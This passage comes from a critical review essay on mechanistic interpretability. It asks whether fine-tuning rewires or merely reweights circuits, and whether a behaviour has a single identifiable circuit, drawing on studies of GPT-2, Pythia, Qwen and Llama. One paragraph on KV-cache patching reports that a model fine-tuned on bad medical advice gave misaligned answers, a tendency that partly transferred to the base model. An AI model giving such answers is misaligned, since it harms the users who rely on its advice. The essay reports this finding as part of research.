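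Most of the experiments used low-rank adapters instead. Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients between a clean and a corrupted prompt, and kept the top 5 per cent. The corrupted prompt might have a minus sign in place of a plus. They then calculated a change rate for the edges:

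change rate = average over checkpoints of (edges that entered or left since the last checkpoint / edges in the initial circuit) × 100%

The change rate for nodes is calculated the same way as the rate for edges. Suppose the initial circuit has 1,000 edges and 200 nodes. If 300 edges enter or leave by the first checkpoint and 100 by the second, the edge rate is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 per cent. If 20 nodes enter or leave by the first checkpoint and 10 by the second, the node rate is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 per cent.

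In the three tasks examined most closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes when all the weights were fine-tuned, with two other kinds of adapter, and in two larger models (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters). The changes became smaller as training went on and accuracy levelled off. Fine-tuning added and removed edges mainly in the middle layers and added components mainly in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly changed.

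### Why edges change more than nodes

Part of this gap comes from how changes are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one edge there, so if fine-tuning replaces 19 of a head's 20 edges, most of its edges change but the head still counts as unchanged. A component also can't enter or leave the circuit without at least one edge doing the same. Edges would therefore probably show a higher rate of change even if they came and went at random.

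The change rate also measures turnover between checkpoints, which can be much larger than the difference between the first and last circuits. An edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, and edges near the 5 per cent cut-off can do this after tiny changes in their scores. Extraction can be unstable even when the model stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) extracted 330 circuits for one task from GPT-2 small under varying settings. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once, only 7 appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits.

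Wang and colleagues checked one source of instability by altering between 10 and 90 per cent of the prompts, extracting the circuit again, and measuring its edge overlap with the original. The overlap was much higher in the base and fine-tuned models than in a model with random weights. This is reassuring about the extraction, but they didn't compare this variation directly with the change between checkpoints, which would have been more informative about fine-tuning.

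### Faithful circuits in a model that fails

Before fine-tuning, the circuits already had faithfulness scores above 80 per cent on most tasks, and 77.5 per cent on addition and subtraction up to 100. It is hard to see how a model that gets most of its sums wrong could have a faithful circuit for arithmetic.

The answer is in the definition of the score:

faithfulness = (1 − |model's performance − circuit's performance| / model's performance) × 100%

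The formula compares the circuit with the model it came from, so the circuit doesn't have to be any good at the task. If performance means accuracy, and the model gets 20 sums in 100 right while the circuit gets 17, faithfulness is 1 − 3/20, or 85 per cent. The circuit needn't even get the same sums right. (The paper also names KL divergence as its measure, which would compare predictions instead of correct answers, but the same point applies. A circuit can faithfully reproduce a bad guess.)

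The function of the base model's circuit is therefore unclear. It may detect that the prompt calls for a number and whether the sign is a plus or a minus, then produce a number of roughly the right size. All of these steps would respond to the corrupted prompts, and the high overlap under altered prompts suggests that the model performs them consistently. After fine-tuning, the circuit also has to get the digits right. Comparing the two circuits then partly compares guessing with calculating, so we should expect their edges to differ.

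*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) handles this problem more cautiously. It tracks circuits through the pretraining of a small OLMo model and leaves a circuit's necessity score blank wherever the model's accuracy is zero. In the last phase of pretraining, accuracy on addition jumped from 2 to 37 per cent. A circuit extracted before the jump would be a poor baseline for one extracted after it.

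Using only questions that both models answer correctly would help here too. This is possible for much of this arithmetic, since Pythia-1.4B gets nearly half of the easiest sums right. For the same reason, "tasks the model cannot do" is too strong a description of this arithmetic.

### Using the changed edges to guide training

Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, CircuitLoRA. Low-rank adapters usually have the same rank in every layer. CircuitLoRA instead works in two steps:

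1. Fine-tune the model once, compare the circuits before and after, and pick the five layers whose edges changed most.
2. Start again from the base model, with adapters of higher rank in those five layers.

They compared it with ordinary adapters and with a version that used five randomly chosen layers. Each result is the mean of five runs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the nine tasks.

| Method | Rank in most layers | Rank in five chosen layers | Share of parameters trained | Mean accuracy |
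|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 16 | 16 | 0.88% | 86.3% |
| Random layers | 8 | 32 | 0.72% | 84.8% |
| CircuitLoRA | 8 | 32 | 0.72% | 88.7% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 32 | 32 | 1.75% | 88.5% |
| Random layers | 32 | 64 | 1.42% | 87.3% |
| CircuitLoRA | 32 | 64 | 1.42% | 89.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 2.46 per cent is the difference in percentage points between the smaller CircuitLoRA and ordinary LoRA of rank 16. The larger version gains only about 1.2 points over rank 32. The smaller version gains 8.8 points on the sequence task, and without that task its average gain falls to about 1.7 points.

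The comparison with random layers is better evidence, because the number of parameters is the same and the smaller CircuitLoRA still scores 4.0 points higher. However, the five chosen layers had their own learning rates, usually higher than the rest. On the sequence task, the smaller CircuitLoRA trained them at twice the rate of the other layers. Some of the gain may come from these separate rates, and it is unclear from the paper whether the random layers had them too.

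Even if the whole gain is real, it is weak evidence about mechanism. It suggests that the layers where edge scores changed are good places for extra parameters, but that would be true whether fine-tuning built new connections there or strengthened old ones. CircuitLoRA needs to be compared with other sensible ways of choosing layers, such as picking those that change most by a measure that ignores circuits. These could well be different layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four models fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. If CircuitLoRA beat adapters placed by attention change, that would be some evidence that the circuit analysis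 had contributed to the gain.

The hardest task in the study gives some support to the opposing view. It combines two steps, as in (61 − 45) × 45, and the base model gets 0.9 per cent right. Wang and colleagues merged the circuits for the two separate operations and found that the result shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the circuit for the combined task. By comparison, the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51. The model therefore seems to have learned a task it almost always failed by drawing heavily on connections it uses for simpler arithmetic, although some of the overlap surely comes from the similar wording of the prompts.

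### Same edges, different results

Fine-tuning can also shift the edges behind a behaviour that the base model already has. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The prompts mentioned a number from a slot machine and then asked one of 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. If the right answer was 27 days, the low anchor might be 15 and the high anchor 49. In all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answers shifted towards the anchor.

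To find the circuit, they measured the correct answer's logit minus the anchor's, with and without the anchor in the prompt, and ranked edges with EAP-IG. Within each family, the important edges were in much the same layers in the base and instruction-tuned models. With the top 5 per cent of edges kept, the two models' circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49, so each shared about 65 per cent of its edges with the other. The low-anchor and high-anchor circuits within a single model had an overlap of 0.49 to 0.55. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than replacing a low anchor with a high one.

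Owusu and colleagues then ran transfer tests. They kept a circuit's activations from the neutral prompt, replaced everything else with activations from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts the circuit recovered. A score of 1 means full recovery, and random circuits of the same size scored about 0.

| Anchor | Model tested | Its own circuit | Its circuit for the other anchor | Circuit from its base or tuned counterpart |
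|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen base | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Low | Qwen tuned | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Low | Llama base | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Low | Llama tuned | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| High | Qwen base | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| High | Qwen tuned | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| High | Llama base | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| High | Llama tuned | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

With low anchors, three of the four models did much worse with their counterpart's circuit than with their own, which is the study's strongest evidence that instruction tuning changed the wiring. Two circuits can evidently share two thirds of their edges and still not be interchangeable, presumably because a few of the edges they don't share matter a lot.

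With high anchors, however, the tuned model's circuit worked better in the Llama base model than the base model's own circuit did. The tuned Llama recovered only 0.408 with its own low-anchor circuit but 0.807 with its high-anchor one, so EAP-IG had clearly not found the best 5 per cent of edges for it. A poor transfer score may therefore sometimes reflect a poor ranking of edges. The problem mostly disappears with larger circuits. Averaged over all sizes, circuits from the counterpart scored between 0.90 and 0.99, against 0.25 to 0.33 for random ones. Instruction tuning seems to have changed which edges matter most within a pathway that both versions have.

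### When does a change count as rewiring?

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning rewires circuits, using three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then had it complete the same sentence. Base models repeated the falsehood 65 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 37 per cent for tuned models.

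They fixed their decision rule in advance, counting an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. High overlap between the important attention heads would count as "gating", where the model uses the same heads with different strengths. Only low head overlap could count as rewiring. The head overlap was 0.60 to 0.82 and the edge overlap was 0.39 to 0.61, so they concluded that instruction tuning gates the circuit.

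Wang and colleagues also found stable components with less stable edges, and they called the result a new circuit. Pandere and colleagues had ruled out calling a change in edges alone rewiring, however much the edges changed. The two papers differ more in their terminology than in their findings about what happens inside models.

The edge overlap also depends on how many edges one compares. For the top 10 edges, all three pairs had an overlap of 0.67. The Qwen pair's overlap was 0.39 for the top 50, the researchers' chosen cut-off, and 0.35 for the top 1,000. At least in Qwen, the most important edges survived fine-tuning better than the rest.

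Ablation gives firmer support for the claim about heads. Removing the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the rate of repeating falsehoods by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones, whose rates were lower to begin with. Removing random sets of late heads had almost no effect on average. The same kinds of heads therefore matter in both versions, but the ablations don't show whether those heads receive their information along the same routes.

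Overlap can be much more erratic than this. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compared the top 300 edges of circuits for "us versus them" bias before and after further training. Training on Shakespeare preserved 88 to 92 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small, but only 2 per cent of those in Llama-2's circuit for favouring one's own group. In Llama-3, another kind of fine-tuning preserved 0 per cent of the edges in that circuit and 84 per cent of those in the circuit for both sides of the bias combined. Fine-tuning may have replaced one circuit and spared the other, but the two are closely related and belong to the same model, so I would want to see a transfer test before believing it.

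### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The kind of training may matter as much as the task. Models often lose old skills as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and reinforcement learning tends to cause less of this than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) attributes the difference to how far training moves the model's outputs. Among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one that keeps outputs close to the original model's.

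Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked to circuits for an explanation of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and learned a mask over its attention heads to find the ones that mattered. The starting model's circuit had 297 of these heads. The new circuit kept 52 per cent of them after supervised fine-tuning and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning. In a run that they followed over two passes through the data, the share kept fell from 63.5 to 59.0 per cent under supervised fine-tuning and rose from 69.8 to 72.5 per cent under reinforcement learning.

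These figures look less impressive when compared with chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had 46 per cent of the heads, so a random set of that size would be expected to retain 46 per cent of the original circuit, only slightly less than the measured 52 per cent. Either supervised fine-tuning changed the circuit almost completely, or the masks vary a lot from one extraction to the next. Extracting the starting model's circuit twice would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

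The evidence has two further problems. The researchers began reinforcement learning from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the higher retention after reinforcement learning would require restoring old heads, not just leaving them alone. They also found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so damage to those circuits doesn't show that the model lost the ones behind its older skills.

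They also report that the reinforcement learning model forgot less even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, but both findings could be true because *RL's Razor* measures the distance on the new task, while this study measured it on tests of old skills.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on maths problems, before and after a final stage of training. They used only problems that both models in a pair solved. Instead of extracting a circuit, they estimated the effect of removing each edge and summarised all the estimates in three ways:

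- Activation intensity is the average size of an edge's score.
- Information complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is higher when they are more varied.
- Kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores and most have scores near the average.

In the three pairs that used reinforcement learning, intensity and complexity mostly rose and kurtosis mostly fell. For one Mistral model on the MATH problems, intensity rose by 13 per cent and kurtosis fell from 285 to 220 in the longest samples. Intensity did not clearly increase in the fourth pair, which used DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own varied attempts activates pathways that were previously little used.

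Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may do the opposite. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), low-rank fine-tuning on short-answer tasks roughly halved the size of the circuits and usually concentrated the scores on fewer edges. But neither study can show whether the edges are new, because strengthening many weak existing connections would raise intensity just as building many new ones would.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked individual attention heads by extracting a circuit every 100 steps while training a small Qwen maths model. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and these joined and left the circuit as the reward changed. When the researchers removed about ten of the heads that supervised fine-tuning had added, scores on every benchmark fell sharply,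 often close to zero.

The researchers' other ablations give more mixed evidence for new machinery. In a model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, removing the new heads lowered the score on a competition test from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, which is one problem out of 30. In a larger version of that model, removing them raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. The circuit comparison is also flawed, because the researchers used each model's own style of answer as the clean text and the other model's as the corrupted text. Some heads may have looked new only because the prompts had changed.

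### An experiment that could decide

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Prakash and colleagues and *Many Biases, One Circuit* studied behaviours that the base models already had, and found that the fine-tuned models still used the old components. The arithmetic study chose behaviours that the base models mostly lacked, and found new edges. But it also counted edges, while the others mainly tested heads, so the effects of task difficulty and method are hard to separate. The studies also used different kinds of training.

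*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) came closest to separating them, because it used one method on both old and new abilities. As a model reads a prompt, its attention heads store a key and a value for each token, which the heads use when processing later tokens. For twelve fine-tuned behaviours in three models, Loos and Eberle gave the base model the keys and values that its fine-tuned version had stored, then let the base model write the answer.

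Habits such as answering in German generally carried over, and harmful tendencies largely did too. When a base Qwen model used the keys and values that a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice had stored for the whole text, it gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 0 per cent for the base model alone. New skills, such as extracting data into a fixed format, mostly did not carry over.

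This fits the idea that fine-tuning switches old behaviours on but has to build new skills. But it doesn't prove that the skills need new connections. If fine-tuning had only strengthened an old circuit that runs while the model writes the answer, the base model would have only the weak version and would still fail. The habits also depended less on the stored keys and values when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights or used a higher learning rate.

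A more decisive experiment would cut the new edges themselves. It could go like this:

1. Take one base model and a series of similar tasks on which its accuracy ranges from poor to good, like the five ranges of addition. Train separate copies on each by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning until they reach the same accuracy. Train another copy on something unrelated as a control.
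2. Extract each circuit several times, using questions that both the base and fine-tuned models answer correctly. Call an edge new only if it appears reliably after fine-tuning and not before, and does not appear in the control.
3. In the fine-tuned model, cut the new edges and leave every component in place. Cut the same number of old edges for comparison, and separately run the base model's circuit with everything else ablated.

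If fine-tuning mainly adjusts circuits, cutting the new edges should barely lower accuracy, and the old circuit should keep most of the improvement when it runs with the fine-tuned weights. If fine-tuning rewires them, cutting the new edges should push accuracy back towards the base model's level. Running this test on tasks of graded difficulty would also show whether the answer changes at some level of difficulty.

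This method would not work for a task on which the base model scores zero, because there would be no correct answers from which to extract the first circuit. Researchers would instead have to start from the circuits for simpler tasks, as with the two-step sums, and cut the edges that join them.

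## Does a behaviour have a single circuit?

An experiment that cuts the "new" edges after fine-tuning assumes that the base model had a definite circuit to compare them with. Sceptics argue that many different parts of a network can pass every test the field uses, so "the circuit for a task" is just whichever one a method happens to return. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine a single value for it. If circuits are not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind won't help, because several circuits would still pass the tests.

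### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

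They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If an activation of 1 or more counts as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if only 2 counts, it computes AND. The researchers accepted an interpretation only if the later neurons could be interpreted consistently with it. Both interpretations can meet this condition, because other neurons can supply the distinction that each one loses. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

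Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether certain neurons hold an intermediate result of an algorithm, researchers replace those neurons' activations with the ones they have on another input, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found both in the same network, with 159 perfect matches in total.

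These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits are presumably smaller ones with spare connections added, and few people would call those rival explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

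Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model performs a vast number of tasks with the same weights, so its behaviour may have fewer alternative explanations than that of these networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

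### Two subgraphs for the indirect object task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. They used mask training, which learns a probability of keeping each edge, and looked for subgraphs that work when every other edge carries zero. After finding one subgraph, they searched again and penalised the search for reusing its edges. The new search minimised the sum of four terms, each with its own weight:

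- the subgraph's error on the task
- the number of edges it keeps
- how well the rest of the model does the task without it
- the overlap with the first subgraph

The last term is new:

overlap penalty = sum of the probabilities of keeping each of the first subgraph's edges / number of edges in the model

On the indirect object task, the first subgraph had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, out of about 32,500. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They share only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and Python documentation, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every subgraph was at least 91 per cent accurate.

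Chen and colleagues call an overlap of 4.1 per cent close to chance, but two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The subgraphs share twice as many, even though the search penalised overlap. Without the penalty, subgraphs from two searches with different random starts overlapped by 18.5 per cent. The 4.1 per cent figure therefore shows how different two successful subgraphs can be, rather than how much two ordinary searches disagree.

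The subgraphs look more alike when compared by components, with an overlap of 64.2 per cent, but much of that overlap would be expected by chance. Each subgraph uses about 70 per cent of the components, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC returned different circuits when the researchers changed the arbitrary order in which it checks the heads of a layer, and edge attribution patching did so when they changed only the names in the sentences. With Edge Pruning, another form of mask training, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the researchers trained them only to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. The lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent when they trained the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Much of the ambiguity therefore seems to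 come from the looser training target, which more circuits can meet.

### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that a task should have several circuits with little overlap:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on a given prompt, whatever other edges are present. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
2. Divide the range of possible effects into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects are almost equal.
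3. If a cell contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so two of them must have little in common.
4. Assume that the model's chosen answer leads every other by a logit margin of at least γ, and that each circuit's logits are within γ/2 of the full model's. Both circuits then give the same answer as the model.

For circuits with s edges out of E, the second step works if

number of ways to choose s edges from E > (2sB/δ + 1)^D

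where B is the largest contribution any edge can make, and D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits measured on each.

The counting is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The fourth step assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model, which is most of what people mean by a faithful circuit. The counting alone shows only that two circuits behave like each other, which could be true even if neither behaved like the full model. The first assumption is also doubtful when a search removes 96 per cent of the edges, because one component's contribution can depend on whether another is present, as with backup heads.

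The inequality is also hard to satisfy. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. If we measure one number per prompt and divide its range into 100 steps, 24 prompts give 10⁴⁸ cells, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. If we count all 32,491 edges instead, the argument can cover about a thousand prompts for circuits as large as Chen and colleagues' first one. But an edge between two heads affects the answer only through what the second head does with it, so the assumption that each edge makes a fixed contribution becomes even harder to defend. The argument makes it plausible that narrow tests accept many circuits, but the experiments are better evidence about GPT-2.

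### Does the intact model use these subgraphs?

Chen and colleagues say their alternative subgraphs are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only when another head fails. Their experiments don't show this, because they run each subgraph with all other edges set to zero, which never happens in normal use.

The smallest subgraph they found has only three edges, yet it gets 86.7 per cent of the indirect object prompts right. The edges lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. The head appears to be one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the logits of the names they attend to. Its query and key inputs are zero here, so it must attend equally to every word. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower the logit of "John"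 about twice as much as that of "Mary", only because "John" occurs twice, and the model would correctly favour "Mary".

If the subgraph works this way, it solves the task with a head that makes the task harder in the intact model, where the head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the right answer's score. The subgraph would then be a poor description of how GPT-2 normally does the task, even though it is part of GPT-2 and succeeds at it. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but few others are possible with only three edges.

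The two larger subgraphs present a similar difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the first one from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. But 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remained, all except the 96 it shares with the first. If the second subgraph were an independent route to the answer, the model should have continued to do well. Either the second subgraph needs the shared edges, or the thousands of other edges still active disrupt it. A better test would replace the values of only the edges unique to the first subgraph, using values from a corrupted prompt instead of zero, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

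Some results even suggest a common core. Twenty searches with the overlap penalty found subgraphs of about 930 edges each, and all of them included the same 11 edges. Twenty random sets of 930 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, though Chen and colleagues emphasise how small the overlap is. The 11 edges alone were more than 90 per cent accurate, and the three-edge subgraph came from them.

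When the researchers banned the three edges, the search could no longer find a subgraph that did the whole task well. It succeeded only when they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. But the answer is then always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other, so a subgraph could pick it by position without detecting which name occurs twice. Solving this easier task without the three edges does not show that the original task can be solved without them.

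The sceptics therefore have a strong case against calling the result of a single search *the* circuit. Their case is weaker against the idea that the intact model has one main way of doing the task, because a subgraph's accuracy in isolation is not enough to test a claim about normal operation.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for disagreement, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much analysts might disagree by accident if each followed published practice. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second auditor using the same tool on the same model reached a different conclusion.

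Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and registered the analysis plan before the main experiment. The plan combined search methods, kinds of ablation, ways to corrupt the prompts, scores, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds, all taken from published code. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold, so the results cover only the other 7,561.

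The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4 per cent. A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers the circuit mainly used and how widely it was spread. These statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, produced for 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, produced for 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers. The choice of score had the most influence, but the statements would still differ in 59.4 per cent of pairs if everyone used the same score.

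Circuit size explains a large part of this. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18 per cent of the total, and their overlap is at most 0.1 per cent, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits, so the searches were finding something real about the model. But when Mahale held size fixed and removed it from the statements, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed in which layers mattered most.

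Mahale also tested whether the circuits were different routes to the same results. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of the prompts on average. That can happen by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

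Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. This is true of the collection as a whole, but the smallest circuits were only about 51 per cent accurate, and two circuits that are guessing will agree only by chance. More than half of the 7,561 circuits had qualified under a single score, comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing a circuit damages performance. A circuit can be important in that sense without being able to do the task alone. Failed circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95 per cent accurate. Still, a careful auditor would reject a circuit that performs at chance, and it would be useful to know how often the statements differ among the circuits that remain.

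The study covers one model and one task, so the 73.2 per cent figure is not an estimate for circuits in general. Mahale registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026.

### Keeping only the stable parts

One response to these findings is to keep only the parts of a circuit that reappear when the data change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing search method. They run it on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and record how often it includes each neuron or edge. A neuron or edge joins the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and is certified as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share. The procedure makes no decision about the rest and leaves them out of the circuit.

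This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each run drops each example with probability p, the certified decisions stay the same under any r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A change can add, remove or replace an example. In the indirect object experiment, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.9, so r = log 0.6 / log 0.95 = 9.96, which rounds down to 9. Each run used about 5 of the 100 prompts, and the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

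Removing unstable edges also made the circuits smaller. On this task, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent of GPT-2's edges to reach full accuracy, while the certified circuit needed 12.9 per cent. The method also improved accuracy in image classifiers. The unstable neurons removed from a circuit for digital watches mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches.

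Anani and colleagues searched for circuits in an image classifier, repeating the whole procedure with 40 random seeds for each of 100 kinds of object. The circuits for the same kind of object overlapped by 97.3 per cent on average. The team presents this as an answer to the instability others had reported.

The stability test in *Certified Circuits* only partly answers whether a behaviour has a single circuit. A new seed changes which random subsets the procedure draws from the same images, but the search method, the score and the kind of ablation stay fixed. With 1,000 subsets per run, how often each neuron is selected barely changes, and most neurons fall on the same side of the threshold every time. Seeds also made little difference in Mahale's experiment, where holding them fixed reduced disagreement by only about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the disagreement came from choices that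 *Certified Circuits* does not vary when it measures stability.

Anani and colleagues' results suggest how much the search method matters. They tried three ways of scoring neurons in the same image classifier. At their best accuracy, the certified circuits from one method kept 33.6 per cent of the neurons, and those from another kept 58.5 per cent. Even if the smaller circuits lay entirely inside the larger ones, they would overlap by only about 57 per cent. A method can give nearly the same result every time and still differ consistently from another method, and the guarantee doesn't show which of them is closer to what the model does.

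### Circuits as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a broader remedy, that interpretability researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, with a margin of error and a test against chance. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study that showed the need for similar checks. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

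Researchers can run a close equivalent of the salmon test on a neural network by replacing its trained weights with random ones. The random network hasn't learned the task, so a method that finds an equally good explanation there has not found anything that training produced. If researchers repeat the analysis on N random networks, they can calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (N + 1)

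With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this with linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model. Every probe beat random guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Random networks still pass on some information about their input words, and a probe can learn from that. Researchers who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited BERT with much more than they had shown.

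This demonstration used probes, and a circuit search might behave differently. The same test would be easy to apply to circuits, using faithfulness as the score, but it would not solve the sceptics' main problem, because it can show that a circuit depends on training but not that the circuit is unique. Méloux and colleagues found all 85 XOR circuits in a single trained network. The paper itself makes this distinction and calls the random-network test a low bar.

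For the harder problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the smallest error among those considered. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them, or at least the range, instead of choosing one. They can also narrow the range by testing each explanation more strictly, for example on its predictions about many different interventions. Chen and colleagues' result with Edge Pruning fits this advice, since the circuits became more alike when they had to match all the model's predictions.

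*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that an edge's importance score, which is used to find circuits, varied greatly from one prompt to the next, even when the researchers measured the effect of patching each edge exactly instead of approximating it. An edge may therefore have no single importance for a task, only an average over some set of prompts. The researchers recommend drawing many new samples from the prompts, with repeats allowed, extracting a circuit from each sample, and reporting how much the circuits vary. This measures the uncertainty due to the prompts. They measure the uncertainty due to the method separately, by varying its settings.

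Both kinds of uncertainty affect comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Using the same method and settings on both models removes some of the disagreement that Mahale found, but near-ties remain a problem. If two circuits explain the base model almost equally well, a tiny change in the weights may make the search return the other one, and the low overlap would then look like rewiring. Transfer tests can check for this. If both circuits work about equally well in both models, the difference in edges is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed anything important.

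## When do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Comparing the edges of two circuits isn't enough to prove that fine-tuning changed a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend stating which operation a component supposedly performs and then testing what that account predicts under an intervention. For a pair of circuits, the obvious intervention is to substitute one for the other and check whether the model still works correctly.

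### Circuits for rare and common words

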